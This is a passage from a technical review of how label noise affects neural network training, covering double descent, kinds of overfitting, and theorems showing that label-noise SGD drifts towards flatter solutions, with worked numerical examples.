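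The recovery in large models depends on which exact fit training finds. Nakkiran and colleagues illustrated double descent with polynomials, and a reader pointed out that scaling the same polynomials differently makes the very large model overfit badly. Nakkiran and colleagues agreed that the scaling matters, although the large model still did better than one near the interpolation threshold.

*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) sets out a more general version of the hypothesis. Test error should peak when a training procedure's effective complexity, the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly, is close to the size of the dataset. The peak could result from changing the model's width, the length of training or the amount of data, and Nakkiran and colleagues observed all three cases. In large networks, test error can fall, rise and fall again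 during training. In a translation task without added noise, 4.5 times as much data made models of intermediate size worse because it moved them closer to the peak.

Later replications confirm that label noise contributes to double descent. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports that test error fell steadily as networks got wider when they were trained on 4,000 correctly labelled MNIST digits. A peak in test error appeared when 10 or 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. A five-layer network on CIFAR-10 showed a peak even without added noise, possibly because CIFAR-10 already contains more labelling mistakes than MNIST.

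Double descent now seems less of a modern mystery than it once did. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades and shows it in linear models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions its practical importance, because it is not expected with early stopping and generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

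### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Once a network has memorised wrong labels, the damage depends on how much each one affects predictions on other inputs. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three outcomes as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error on new inputs falls to the lowest possible value, tempered if it settles above that value but below chance level, and catastrophic if it ends up no better than guessing.

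Nearest-neighbour prediction, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training example, illustrates the difference. Suppose there are two classes, a random 10 per cent of the training labels are flipped, and the dataset is so large that close neighbours always have the same true class. The table gives the error measured against the true classes.

| Method | Fits every stored label? | Error on new inputs | Outcome |
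|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest neighbour | Yes | 10% | Tempered |
| Majority vote of 5 neighbours | No | 0.9% | Tempered |
| Majority vote of 11 neighbours | No | 0.03% | Tempered |
| Majority vote, with more voters as the data grow | No | Approaches 0 | Benign |
| Look up stored inputs, guess for all others | Yes | 50% | Catastrophic |

If each label has an independent 10 per cent chance of being flipped, a prediction copied from the nearest neighbour is wrong whenever that neighbour's label is flipped. A majority vote of the five nearest neighbours is wrong only if at least three of their labels are flipped, which has a probability of 0.86 per cent. Fitting every label is not necessarily harmful, though. Some smoothing methods fit each wrong label exactly but return to the correct answer within a tiny distance, and the affected region shrinks as data accumulate.

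Networks trained until they fit every label behave much like a single-nearest-neighbour classifier. Mallinar and colleagues trained large networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 with varying shares of flipped labels. More data did not remove the effect of the noise. Across their classification experiments, test error approached a linear function of the share of flipped labels, with a slope of about one, so flipping 10 per cent of labels led to roughly 10 per cent errors. In an experiment on house numbers, similar networks came close to zero error as the data grew, even with considerable noise, when training was stopped early. The same network can thus be benign early in training and tempered later. The study used datasets of moderate size at most and left larger models to future work.

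Kernel regression describes very wide networks in the lazy regime. For a standard type of network with inputs of dimension d, fitting noisy numerical labels exactly adds about σ²/d to the squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With ten-dimensional inputs, the added error is about a tenth of the noise variance, however much data there is. The derivation uses an approximation from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but the result matched simulations. The Gaussian kernel, which is smoother, gives catastrophic overfitting. Earlier proofs of benign overfitting mostly assume that the number of dimensions grows with the number of examples, which does not happen in real datasets.

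### Larger models and more data

Larger models often cope better with fixed noise, because they have room to store the exceptions separately from the rule. Arpit and colleagues found that networks for MNIST needed more units to reach their best performance when the training set contained noise examples, but they saw no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10. In Liu and Lu's modular arithmetic experiments, test accuracy beyond the interpolation threshold generally rose or held steady with model size. Even when 80 per cent of the answers were wrong, the network had learned the rule internally, although this was not apparent from its output. Liu and Lu decomposed each neuron's weights into waves and kept only the strongest one, and the reduced network was almost perfectly accurate on new sums. This works because modular addition has a known solution in terms of waves. Their more general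 method for separating the rule from the memorised answers recovered much less.

*Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) reports that when the noise is high relative to the number of examples, test loss can rise again in very wide networks, in which case an intermediate width is best.

How quickly more data dilutes random errors depends on the training method. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, studied a case with no labelling mistakes. Each input has a true probability of belonging to a class, and its label is drawn once from that probability. Only s of the d input features matter. There are more examples than features, so the model usually cannot fit every label, but the randomness in the labels still misleads it.

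Ordinary gradient descent on a linear classifier then has an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n, and early stopping does not remove it. If each weight is instead a product of two parameters, as in the model f(x) = abx, the excess loss falls to order s log d/n. With d = 1,000 features, s = 5 of them relevant, and n = 100,000 examples, these expressions are about 0.01 and 0.0003, leaving out constant factors. Training on the true probabilities instead of single outcomes would remove this excess loss for both models.

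### Errors that depend on the input

Nearly all the favourable results above assume that wrong labels are scattered at random or depend only on the true class. In one experiment, Rolnick and colleagues directed the errors towards particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong class was almost as frequent as the correct one. They did not test errors that depend on the image.

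Every remedy described here can fail on such errors. Suppose again that 10 per cent of labels are wrong, but that the wrong labels are exactly those of the dark photographs. The neighbours of a dark photograph are other dark photographs, so a majority vote among them is wrong however many take part. The error stays at 10 per cent even with unlimited data, whereas the vote brought it close to zero when the errors were random.

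The same reasoning applies to the order of learning. Because darkness is a shared pattern, the wrong labels' effects on the gradient add up instead of cancelling. The network can learn these labels as early as the correct ones, in which case stopping early preserves the mistake. Early-learning regularisation would reinforce it, because it uses the network's early predictions as targets. The theorem of Li and colleagues requires the share of wrong labels in each cluster to stay below a cap, which a cluster of dark photographs would exceed even though the overall rate is low. A validation set labelled by the same annotators would not reveal the problem, since its dark photographs would have the same wrong labels.

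## 2019: the first proof that label noise favours simple solutions

A network cannot memorise label noise that is drawn afresh at every training step. Even once the network fits the clean labels exactly, the noise keeps moving its weights slightly in random directions. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, first released in 2019, Guy Blanc, Neha Gupta, Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant proved that these small movements add up to a slow drift through the set of zero-loss solutions, towards points where the network's output is less sensitive to its weights.

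Blanc and colleagues call An's 1996 analysis the closest to their own, but note that it was not detailed enough to reveal the drift.

### The theorem

The theorem applies to SGD with squared loss and with independent, bounded, zero-mean noise on the labels. The network can have any width, depth and pattern of connections, as long as its output is a smooth function of its weights. The quantity that the noise lowers is

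R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ; θ)‖²

Here ‖∇f‖² is the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. It is large if a small change in the weights changes the prediction a lot. R is the average of ‖∇f‖² over the training examples. The Hessian of the squared loss is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, whose trace is R, plus a term proportional to the errors f − y. That term is zero when every prediction is exact, so R equals the trace of the Hessian on the zero-loss set. A low R therefore means a flat solution, in the sense used in this report.

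Blanc and colleagues write in their informal summary that a zero-loss point attracts the training process if and only if it is a local minimum of R within the zero-loss set. The formal theorem is weaker. It covers training that starts very close to a zero-loss point and runs for η^(−1.6) steps with a sufficiently small learning rate η. If R slopes along the zero-loss set at that point, the weights almost certainly move at least order η^0.4 away, and R falls by a similar amount. If R has no slope there, the weights stay within η^0.44 of the point, which is a smaller distance when η is small.

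The theorem shows that every point where the function has a slope is unstable. Because the slope is zero at maxima and saddle points as well as at minima, the theorem does not show that training settles only at minima.

### How shaking becomes drift

When the network fits an example exactly, noise ε in the label still moves the weights by ηε∇f. This step is perpendicular to the zero-loss set, because ∇f points in the direction in which the output changes fastest, and the output is constant along that set. If the zero-loss set is the floor of a valley, the noise pushes the weights up one wall or the other.

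The loss then pulls them back. Let s be the distance from the floor and g the length of ∇f. To a first approximation, each step changes s as follows:

s ← (1 − ηg²) s + ηεg

Steeper walls (a larger g) strengthen both the kicks and the pull back. These effects balance, so at a small learning rate s² averages about ησ²/2 however steep the walls are. Physicists call this combination of random kicks and a steady pull towards a centre an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, hence the paper's title.

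The distance s averages zero because the weights spend equal time on each wall. However, shaking of the same width raises the loss more where the valley is narrow. At a distance s from the floor, the loss is about ½g²s², which averages ησ²g²/4. The weights can reduce this average loss by moving along the floor to a place where g is smaller.

The same effect is visible in the gradient. On one wall, the error f − y is positive and ∇f points in a slightly different direction than on the floor. On the opposite wall, the error is negative and the change in ∇f is also reversed. The product of the two has the same sign on both walls, so it doesn't average out. Over many steps it adds up to an average movement of

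−(η²σ²/4) ∇R

per step along the floor. Across the valley, the pull of the walls keeps this small push in check. Along the floor nothing opposes it, and it accumulates.

The weights therefore settle across the valley within on the order of 1/η steps, but take on the order of 1/η² steps to drift along its floor. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes a fast random walk across the valley that causes a slow, nearly deterministic movement along it. The 2026 review by Huang and Deng still gives essentially the same description.

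With many training examples, there are many directions across the valley, some steeper than others. The argument still holds because the strength of the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature of the loss in that direction. Later theorists often use this proportionality as their definition of label noise. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025), for example, uses it to study Adam, a popular variant of SGD.

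SGD on clean labels has no such drift once it fits the data exactly. Its noise comes from differences between the examples' gradients, and these gradients are all zero when every error is zero. HaoChen and colleagues point out that SGD would stay at such a point for ever, even if the solution were poor.

### The product model step by step

The product model from the first section illustrates all of this with two weights, u and v. We again use one training example with label 1, and R is the trace u² + v², which is lowest at u = v = 1.

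Let r = uv − 1 − ε be the error that training sees, noise included. Each step then multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²r². Suppose training starts at u = 4 and v = ¼, with η = 0.01 and noise of +1 or −1 (so σ = 1). The model already fits the label, but the weights are very unequal and R is about 16. The first step has two possible outcomes:

| Noise in the first step | u | v | Output uv | u² − v² |
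|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 15.9375 |
| +1 | 4.0025 | 0.29 | 1.16 | 15.9359 |
| −1 | 3.9975 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 15.9359 |

The two outcomes average to the starting point, so the kick favours neither direction. But either outcome reduces the imbalance, because r is squared in the formula. The following steps bring the output back towards 1 and barely affect the imbalance, so the weights return to the valley floor at a slightly more balanced point.

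The return is fast. Each step removes about 16 per cent of the output's deviation from 1, so less than a hundredth of the original kick is left after 27 steps. The imbalance, by contrast, shrinks by only about η²σ² = 0.01 per cent per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. (At the start it is some 9 per cent faster, because the wobbling output makes r² slightly larger than 1 on average.)

| Steps (approximate) | u | v | u² − v² | R = u² + v² |
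|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 15.94 | 16.06 |
| 6,900 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 7.97 | 8.22 |
| 20,700 | 1.55 | 0.64 | 1.99 | 2.82 |
| 34,500 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 2.06 |

Apart from the wobble, the output is 1 in every row. The drift can therefore improve predictions only in models where different solutions that fit the training data exactly give different predictions for new inputs.

Without fresh noise, the drift stops as soon as the model fits its label, even if the label is wrong. If the stored label is 1.5, for example, the imbalance falls by less than 0.01 per cent before r reaches zero, and training ends at about u = 4.01 and v = 0.37, where the loss is no flatter than at the start.

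Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, analysed the same model without assuming a small learning rate. Near the balanced point, with weak noise, the imbalance shrinks at a rate of η²σ²/(1 − η) per step. The factor 1/(1 − η) makes almost no difference at η = 0.01 but doubles the rate at η = 0.5. Simulations matched the formula. Hofmann's noise is Gaussian, so an occasional extreme value can increase the imbalance in a single step, but the long-run trend is still downwards.

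It also matters that the noise enters through the label. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) compared three ways of training a product model on noisy data. The imbalance stayed constant with very small steps and no sampling noise, shrank to zero with SGD, and grew without limit with Gaussian noise added directly to the weight updates. Such Gaussian noise also pushes the weights along the valley floor, where nothing pulls them back, so they keep wandering further away.

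A similar identity holds in wider models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, studied networks in which each hidden neuron has a vector of input weights w and one output weight a. For an input x, one step changes ‖w‖² − a² by

η²r² (a²‖x‖² − (w·x)²)

In their set-up the output weights start small, so this change is usually negative and the input weights shrink. They proved that the shrinkage eventually takes a very wide network out of the lazy regime. But the change is positive if the input is nearly at right angles to w, so the steady decline in the two-weight model is a special case.

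### Low-rank matrices and simpler curves

Blanc and colleagues tested their theory on problems where they could say what a simple solution would be. In one of these, matrix sensing, the task is to reconstruct an unknown matrix from weighted sums of its entries. Their matrix had 100 rows and 100 columns but a rank of only 5, meaning that all its columns are combinations of five. They used 2,500 random weighted sums as training data. A symmetric matrix of this size has 5,050 independent entries, about twice the number of measurements, but one of rank 5 has only about 490 degrees of freedom. The data are therefore sufficient only for a learner that looks for a low-rank solution.

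The model was X = UUᵀ, where U is also a 100 by 100 matrix and starts as the identity matrix, which has full rank. The training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. The test error levelled off at a high value without noise, but fell to zero when fresh Gaussian noise was added to the measurements. This happened much later than the fall in training error, after a time that grew with the inverse square of the learning rate, as the theory predicts.

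The regulariser explains this result. Averaged over random measurements, R is 202 times the sum of the squared entries of U. That sum equals the nuclear norm of X, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, and minimising the nuclear norm is a standard way to find low-rank matrices. Blanc and colleagues did not work out how close R is to its average for a particular set of 2,500 measurements, so this step of the explanation is not proved. Earlier work had recovered low-rank matrices with noiseless gradient descent, but it required a very small starting point and a limit on the number of steps, neither of which was needed with label noise in this experiment.

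In a second test, a two-layer ReLU network learned a curve through 12 points. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each hidden neuron adds one kink to the curve. Without label noise, five random initialisations led to noticeably different curves through the points. With noise, ten runs gave much simpler curves. In one pair of runs, the final curve length was about 5.2 without noise and 4.3 with it. In the noisy run, the training loss first fell close to zero, and the curve then shortened over a much longer period.

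Blanc and colleagues also proved that if, between the first and last data points, one of these curves switches between bending upwards and downwards more often than the data require, then a small change to the weights lowers R without affecting the fit. The change weakens two neurons with opposite kinks so that the effects on the curve cancel at every data point. Both neurons then have smaller outputs at some of the points, which lowers R because R contains the squares of those outputs. The main theorem assumes a smooth network, which a ReLU network isn't, so Blanc and colleagues had to treat the slope at each kink as zero.

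The effect disappears, in theory and in the paper's experiments, if training adjusts only one layer of a ReLU network. If only the output weights change, ∇f consists of the outputs of the hidden neurons, which stay fixed, so R is the same for every exact fit, as in linear regression. If only the hidden layer changes, R depends on which neurons are active at which data points, so it is constant except for sudden jumps, and its gradient between jumps is zero.

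For smooth networks, the analysis covered only a single training example. With tanh neurons, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, a network of any width at a stable point behaves as if it had only one kind of active neuron, and the others contribute nothing.

These are small problems, and only the matrix experiment measured error on new data. A shorter curve is better only if the true relationship is simple. Blanc and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear what "simple" should mean for inputs with more than one dimension, because counting changes in bending does not extend to them in the obvious way.

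### Stored labels that contradict each other

Label noise can produce the drift even when it is fixed rather than redrawn at each step. Blanc and colleagues observe that label noise SGD is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, once with label y + δ and once with label y − δ. A model gives only one output for each input, so it cannot fit both labels and the error never disappears.

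In the product model, this means storing the labels 2 and 0 and choosing one at random in each step. The errors are then the same as with a label of 1 and noise of ±1, and the weights become balanced in the same way. If each step uses both copies, the two errors average to uv − 1, which goes to zero, and the drift stops. The drift therefore requires labels that the model cannot fit and steps that sample them unevenly. The experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, which used contradictory copies of images, met both conditions.

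Blanc and colleagues suggested that any data hard enough to keep the updates large might have a similar effect without added noise, but they left the question open. Ziyin and colleagues later proved a related result for models in which multiplying one group of weights by a constant and dividing another by it leaves the output unchanged. These include ReLU networks and parts of the transformer, the architecture of current language models. Ordinary sampling noise also drives the two groups towards a particular balance, as long as the noise does not vanish. Their proof approximates the separate steps of SGD with a continuous random process, which is accurate when the learning rate is small.

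### Limits of the proof

In their informal summary, Blanc and colleagues mistakenly give the weight of the regulariser as the learning rate times the standard deviation of the noise. Their detailed proof shows that the drift is proportional to the variance. In the product model, doubling σ from 1 to 2 therefore cuts the time the imbalance takes to halve from 6,900 steps to about 1,700, rather than the 3,450 implied by the summary. The mistake does not affect the formal theorem, which sets the variance to 1, so the standard deviation is also 1.

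A more serious limitation is that the proof is local. The drift moves the weights by order η² per step and the theorem covers η^(−1.6) steps, so the total distance is of order η^0.4, which goes to zero as the learning rate η shrinks. The table applies the formula to the product model with σ = 1.

| Learning rate η | Steps covered by the theorem | Reduction in imbalance over those steps | Steps needed to halve the imbalance |
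|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 15% | 6,900 |
| 0.0001 | 2.5 million | 2.5% | 69 million |
| 0.000001 | 4 billion | 0.4% | 690 billion |

Li, Wang and Arora conclude that an analysis must cover on the order of η^(−2) steps to capture movement that doesn't vanish. Damian and colleagues add that in a large network the guaranteed movement is too small to affect the model's predictions.

Applying the theorem again from each new position does not solve the problem, because the proof needs a learning rate that is small compared with the gentlest slope across the valley, and Damian and colleagues note that this slope can become smaller as the weights move. HaoChen and colleagues also point out that once the weights have left the neighbourhood of the first zero-loss point, the local argument no longer shows whether they reach another such point or get stuck on the way. The matrix and curve experiments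 suggest that the drift continues much further than the theorem guarantees, but a proof of where it ends came only with the work of 2020 to 2022.

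## 2020–2022: how strong the effect is and where training ends up

The 2019 theorem showed that label noise starts a drift towards flatter exact fits, but it covered only a very short distance of that drift. In 2020, HaoChen and colleagues proved that in one simple model the drift leads to the correct solution. A year later, Damian and colleagues identified the quantity that training lowers in smooth models in general, and Li, Wang and Arora described the entire path for very small learning rates.

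### Noise that depends on the weights

HaoChen and colleagues start from a random walk with no data. A single weight v begins at 1, and each step multiplies it by either 1 + η or 1 − η with equal probability. One step up and one step down together multiply v by 1 − η², so v shrinks. With η = 0.1, a typical run of 1,000 steps multiplies v by 0.99 five hundred times, which leaves it at about 0.007. The average over all runs stays at 1 because a few runs grow very large. If each step instead adds or subtracts 0.1 whatever the size of v, the weight has no tendency to shrink, and after 1,000 steps it is typically about 3 away from its starting value.

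Label noise can act like the first walk. The model in the paper is f(x) = ⟨v², x⟩, which is short for

f(x) = v₁²x₁ + v₂²x₂ + … + v_d²x_d

The derivative of f with respect to vⱼ is 2vⱼxⱼ, so an error in the label moves each weight in proportion to its current size. Label noise therefore moves small weights only slightly, and they tend to stay small. A weight remains large only if fitting the data keeps increasing it.

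The theorem covers a problem with many more weights than examples. The correct solution has r weights equal to 1 and all others equal to 0, and training starts with every weight at the same value τ, which may be large. Given on the order of r² random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, label noise SGD has at least a 90 per cent chance of recovering every weight to any desired accuracy.

The proof has three stages, each with a lower learning rate than the one before. In the first, the noise outweighs the data and shrinks all the weights below 1/d. In the second, the data bring the r relevant weights back up to within 0.1 of their correct values, while the noise keeps shrinking the others. The third removes the remaining error.

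Without noise, gradient descent from large initial weights is in the lazy regime. It stops at a nearby exact fit to the training data that uses nearly all the weights and predicts badly on new data.

The theorem requires extremely strong noise, with a standard deviation of at least order τ²d². For 1,000 weights that start at 1, this means label errors of around a million, offset by a tiny learning rate. The theorem proves that the drift can reach a good solution, but it doesn't show what noise levels work in practice.

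### Why Gaussian noise does less

A simpler way to make training noisy is to add Gaussian noise of equal strength to every weight at each step, which is known as Langevin dynamics. When the steps are small, the process should eventually settle into a distribution in which low-loss regions are more likely than high-loss ones.

HaoChen and colleagues proved that in their model no such distribution exists if there are at most a third as many examples as weights. This holds with high probability over the random data, for any noise strength, even in the easiest case, where the correct value of every weight is zero. The all-zero solution is the flattest, but there are so many slightly sharper exact fits that together they outweigh it.

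The product model f = uv with label 1 shows how this can happen. The exact fits form a valley along uv = 1, with a width proportional to 1/√(u² + v²), or roughly 1/u once u is large. The stretch from u = 10 to u = 100 is ten times as long as the stretch from 1 to 10 but about a tenth as wide, so the two have about the same area. Each further tenfold stretch adds about the same area again, so the total area is infinite. Gaussian noise spreads the weights over this whole area, and the flat part near u = v = 1 is a vanishing share of it.

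In an experiment with 40 examples and 100 weights, 5 of them relevant, label noise led to a much better solution than Gaussian noise, even though the Gaussian runs had a tuned noise strength and four times as many steps. The weights in the Gaussian runs eventually diverged.

They also trained VGG19, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100. Increasing the batch size from 26 to 256 images lowered its accuracy. Label noise recovered all of the lost accuracy, an improvement of about 15 percentage points, while tuned Gaussian noise on the weights recovered only about 2.

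Fluctuations may not explain all of that difference. The "label noise" in this test combined zero-mean noise on the gradient at the network's outputs with random label flips, whose probability started at 10 per cent. The flips also change the average loss in the same way as label smoothing. HaoChen and colleagues switched off weight decay and batch normalisation, two standard training aids, to isolate the effect of the noise, so the gain could be smaller in an ordinary training run.

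### The loss that label noise SGD lowers

Damian and colleagues showed that label noise SGD behaves like gradient descent on a different loss:

L(θ) + λR(θ), with λ = ησ²/B

L is the ordinary training loss and R penalises sharpness. The formula for R follows from the size of the fluctuations across the valley. Take a valley with a single steep direction of curvature h, and let s be the distance from its floor. Each step shrinks s by a factor of 1 − ηh and adds a random kick with variance ηλh. Once the kicks and the shrinking balance, the variance V of s no longer changes:

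V = (1 − ηh)² V + ηλh, which gives V = λ/(2 − ηh)

At a distance s from the floor, the loss is ½hs², or ½hV on average. If h varies along the floor, the weights feel a push towards lower h with a strength of ½V = λ/(4 − 2ηh) per unit of change in h. The function whose slope is 1/(4 − 2ηh) is

R(h) = −(1/2η) log(1 − ηh/2) = h/4 + ηh²/16 + η²h³/48 + …

With many steep directions, R is the sum of this expression over all eigenvalues of the Hessian. For a small learning rate, R is approximately a quarter of the Hessian's trace, which agrees with the drift in the 2019 proof.

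At larger learning rates, R penalises high curvature more than the trace does. The table compares how strongly R and the trace alone would each push training towards lower curvature.

| ηh | Push relative to the trace |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 20 |

Gradient descent becomes unstable at ηh = 2, and the formula no longer applies. At the balanced point of the product model, h is 2, so the relative push is 1/(1 − η). Hofmann found the same factor in 2026 by analysing the product model directly.

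The extra terms can make training favour one of two solutions with the same trace. Suppose one has curvatures 10 and 10 and the other has 19 and 1. With η = 0.001, R is about 5.0 for both. With η = 0.1, it is 6.9 for the first and 15.2 for the second, so training favours the first, whose largest curvature is smaller. Close to the limit of stability, R depends mostly on the largest eigenvalue.

### What λ means in practice

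Multiplying both the learning rate and the batch size by eight leaves λ unchanged, which fits a common rule of thumb for large-batch training.

The speed of the drift is a separate matter. Each step moves the weights by ηλ times the slope of R, so a noticeable drift takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. These are two possible settings for a regression problem:

| | Learning rate η | Noise σ | Batch size B | λ | Steps, 1/(ηλ) |
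|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate, small batch | 0.1 | 0.5 | 32 | 0.00078 | 13,000 |
| Low learning rate, large batch | 0.01 | 0.5 | 256 | 0.0000098 | 10 million |

Even a tiny λ eventually affects which exact fit training reaches, because L is the same at every exact fit and only R differs. But in the second setting, most training runs would stop long before the preference had much effect. A larger λ speeds up the drift, but it also worsens the fit to the training data and causes fluctuations whose size grows with √λ.

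### How the proof reaches further

The 2019 argument worked only close to a single exact fit. Damian and colleagues divide training into short stretches, each with its own reference point. Within a stretch, the weights follow gradient descent on L + λR, apart from random fluctuations and a small error. Each stretch lowers this loss by at least a fixed amount unless the weights are already near a stationary point, where the loss has almost no slope. Because the loss can fall only so far, training must come close to a stationary point within a bounded number of steps.

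The nearly flat directions across the valley, which prevented a repeated use of the 2019 theorem, turn out to contribute too little to matter.

For small λ, every exact fit is nearly a stationary point of L + λR, so a theorem that training reaches a nearly stationary point of that loss could hold without any drift. Damian and colleagues therefore measure the slope of L/λ + R, which is small only if R is nearly level along the zero-loss set. In a typical case, their bound on the number of steps grows with the inverse sixth power of the permitted slope, so halving the slope multiplies the bound by 64.

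### Label flips and momentum

The theory also covers random label flips in classification with two classes. Suppose each label is +1 or −1 and flips with probability p at every step. Under the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the average loss on an example is lowest when the output, counted as positive towards the correct class, equals

c = log((1 − p)/p)

For p = 0.2, c is about 1.39, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 80 per cent for the correct class. An "exact fit" now means that every output equals c. At that point, correct labels push the output up with strength 0.2 in 80 per cent of steps, and wrong labels push it down with strength 0.8 in the other 20 per cent. These pushes average to zero, but their variance is p(1 − p) = 0.16, which replaces σ² in the formula for λ.

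With squared loss on the same labels, the outputs settle at 1 − 2p = 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

Momentum, a common addition to SGD, makes each step continue part of the previous one. If the share that carries over is β, the strength becomes

λ = ησ²/(B(1 − β))

The usual momentum value, β = 0.9, makes λ ten times larger. Damian and colleagues suggest that this is why label noise worked better with momentum in their experiments. But this much momentum also makes the weights move about ten times as far in response to a steady gradient, and plain SGD with ten times the learning rate would have the same λ.

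*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) shows theoretically that SGD behaves similarly with and without momentum when the learning rate is small and gradient noise is the main source of instability. In its experiments on ImageNet and language models, momentum had limited benefit when the best learning rate was not very large. The tenfold increase is therefore best understood as a higher effective learning rate, which one could also set directly.

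Momentum makes the drift along the valley much faster. Cowsik, Can and Glorioso (2022), in *Flatter, faster*, calculated that the drift time is proportional to (1 − β)²/η², so β = 0.9 makes the drift a hundred times faster than no momentum. In the second setting in the table, this would cut 10 million steps to about 100,000. But fluctuations across the valley take on the order of 1/(1 − β) steps to settle, so too much momentum slows training. Training is fastest when the two times match, which happens when 1 − β is proportional to η^(2/3). If β = 0.9 is best at one learning rate, a learning rate ten times lower calls for β of about 0.98. The rule held in small test problems and for two networks trained on images.

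### Escaping from poor fits

Damian and colleagues tested their theory with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the two poor starting points described earlier. One network had been trained on the whole dataset at every step and had a test accuracy of 76 per cent. The other had first memorised random labels and had a test accuracy of 48 per cent. They trained each network for another 1,000 passes over the data with random label flips.

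From one starting point, test accuracy rose from 76 per cent to the level that ordinary minibatch SGD reaches with a random start. From the other, it rose from 48 per cent to within one percentage point of that level. The trace of the Hessian fell over the same period and correlated strongly with test accuracy. Higher learning rates had a stronger effect, as the formula for λ predicts.

The learning rate, rather than the label flips, could explain some of the test's result. Training from the 48 per cent start used a learning rate of 0.01 before the flips began, and the later runs tried several learning rates. A higher learning rate can make a sharp solution unstable even without label noise, because gradient descent cannot stay in a region whose curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Runs with the same learning rates but no flips would have separated the two effects. The theorem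 for flips also covers only two classes, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten.

### The whole path at small learning rates

Damian and colleagues proved where the drift can lead, but not which path it takes. Li, Wang and Arora derived that path in the limit of very small learning rates.

Let Y be the exact fit that training would reach if the noise stopped now and gradient descent continued in tiny steps. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights towards Y but does not change it, so any movement of Y comes from the noise. Tracking Y therefore separates the slow drift from the fast shaking across the valley.

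They then measure time in units of 1/η² steps, so that t = 1 means 10,000 steps when η = 0.01. As η goes to zero, Y follows a smooth path:

dY/dt = −(σ²/4) × (slope of the Hessian's trace along the zero-loss set)

The learning rate changes how quickly the weights move along the path, but not the path itself. In the product model with σ = 1, for example, the imbalance u² − v² halves every time t increases by 0.69, which takes 6,900 steps at η = 0.01 and 690,000 at η = 0.001. The 2019 theorem covers η^(−1.6) steps, which takes it only to t = η^0.4, or about 0.16 for η = 0.01, while the new result holds up to any fixed t.

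Although label noise is random, the limiting path is not, because the noise pushes the weights only across the valley. Gaussian noise also pushes them along the floor, and Li, Wang and Arora show that the limiting path Y then keeps moving at random. Y also drifts towards points where the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues is lower. Gaussian noise therefore favours some exact fits over others too, but by a different measure of flatness from label noise.

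### Fewer examples for sparse problems

Li, Wang and Arora also used their result to improve on the 2020 theorem. Each coefficient in their model is wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², so it can be positive or negative. In the correct solution, at most κ of the d coefficients are nonzero. If every input feature is +1 or −1, the trace is four times the sum of all uⱼ² + vⱼ². For a given wⱼ, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero, and it then equals |wⱼ|. The flattest exact fit is therefore the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, a quantity statisticians have long minimised to find solutions with few nonzero coefficients.

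The table shows how many training examples each method needs, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Method | Examples needed | With d = 10,000 and κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent in the lazy regime | d | 10,000 |
| Label noise SGD, 2020 theorem | κ² | 2,500 |
| Label noise SGD, 2021 theorem | κ ln d | 460 |

Every method needs at least κ ln d examples, up to a constant factor. With 460 examples and Gaussian inputs, gradient descent in the lazy regime would have an expected error at least 95 per cent as large as that of a model that always predicts zero.

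The new theorem also needs only one learning rate instead of a schedule of three, and it holds for almost any starting point. It guarantees that a small enough learning rate and a long enough training time exist, but gives no values for either.

The large gap in the table depends on how large gradient descent's initial weights are. Gradient descent also favours sparse solutions when these weights are very small, as earlier work on the same models had shown. Label noise leads to the sparse solution even when they are large.

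The escape from the lazy regime that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues proved for two-layer linear networks takes on the order of 1/(η²σ²√m) steps, up to a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of hidden neurons. But they count the network as having escaped once every hidden neuron's weights have moved by more than 1/√m. This distance is tiny in a very wide network, so the escape marks the start of feature learning and is weak evidence of how much the network goes on to learn.

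### Why ordinary minibatch noise is different

Ordinary minibatch noise vanishes at an exact fit, because every example's gradient is then zero, while label noise keeps the weights moving.

*Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) extended the method of Li, Wang and Arora to many kinds of noise and compared how fast each kind acts. In each case, σ² is the variance of the noise.

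| Type of noise | Steps needed for movement along the zero-loss set |
|---|---|
| Dropout | Order 1/(ησ²) |
| Label noise | Order 1/(η²σ²) |
| Minibatch noise | No movement on either time scale |

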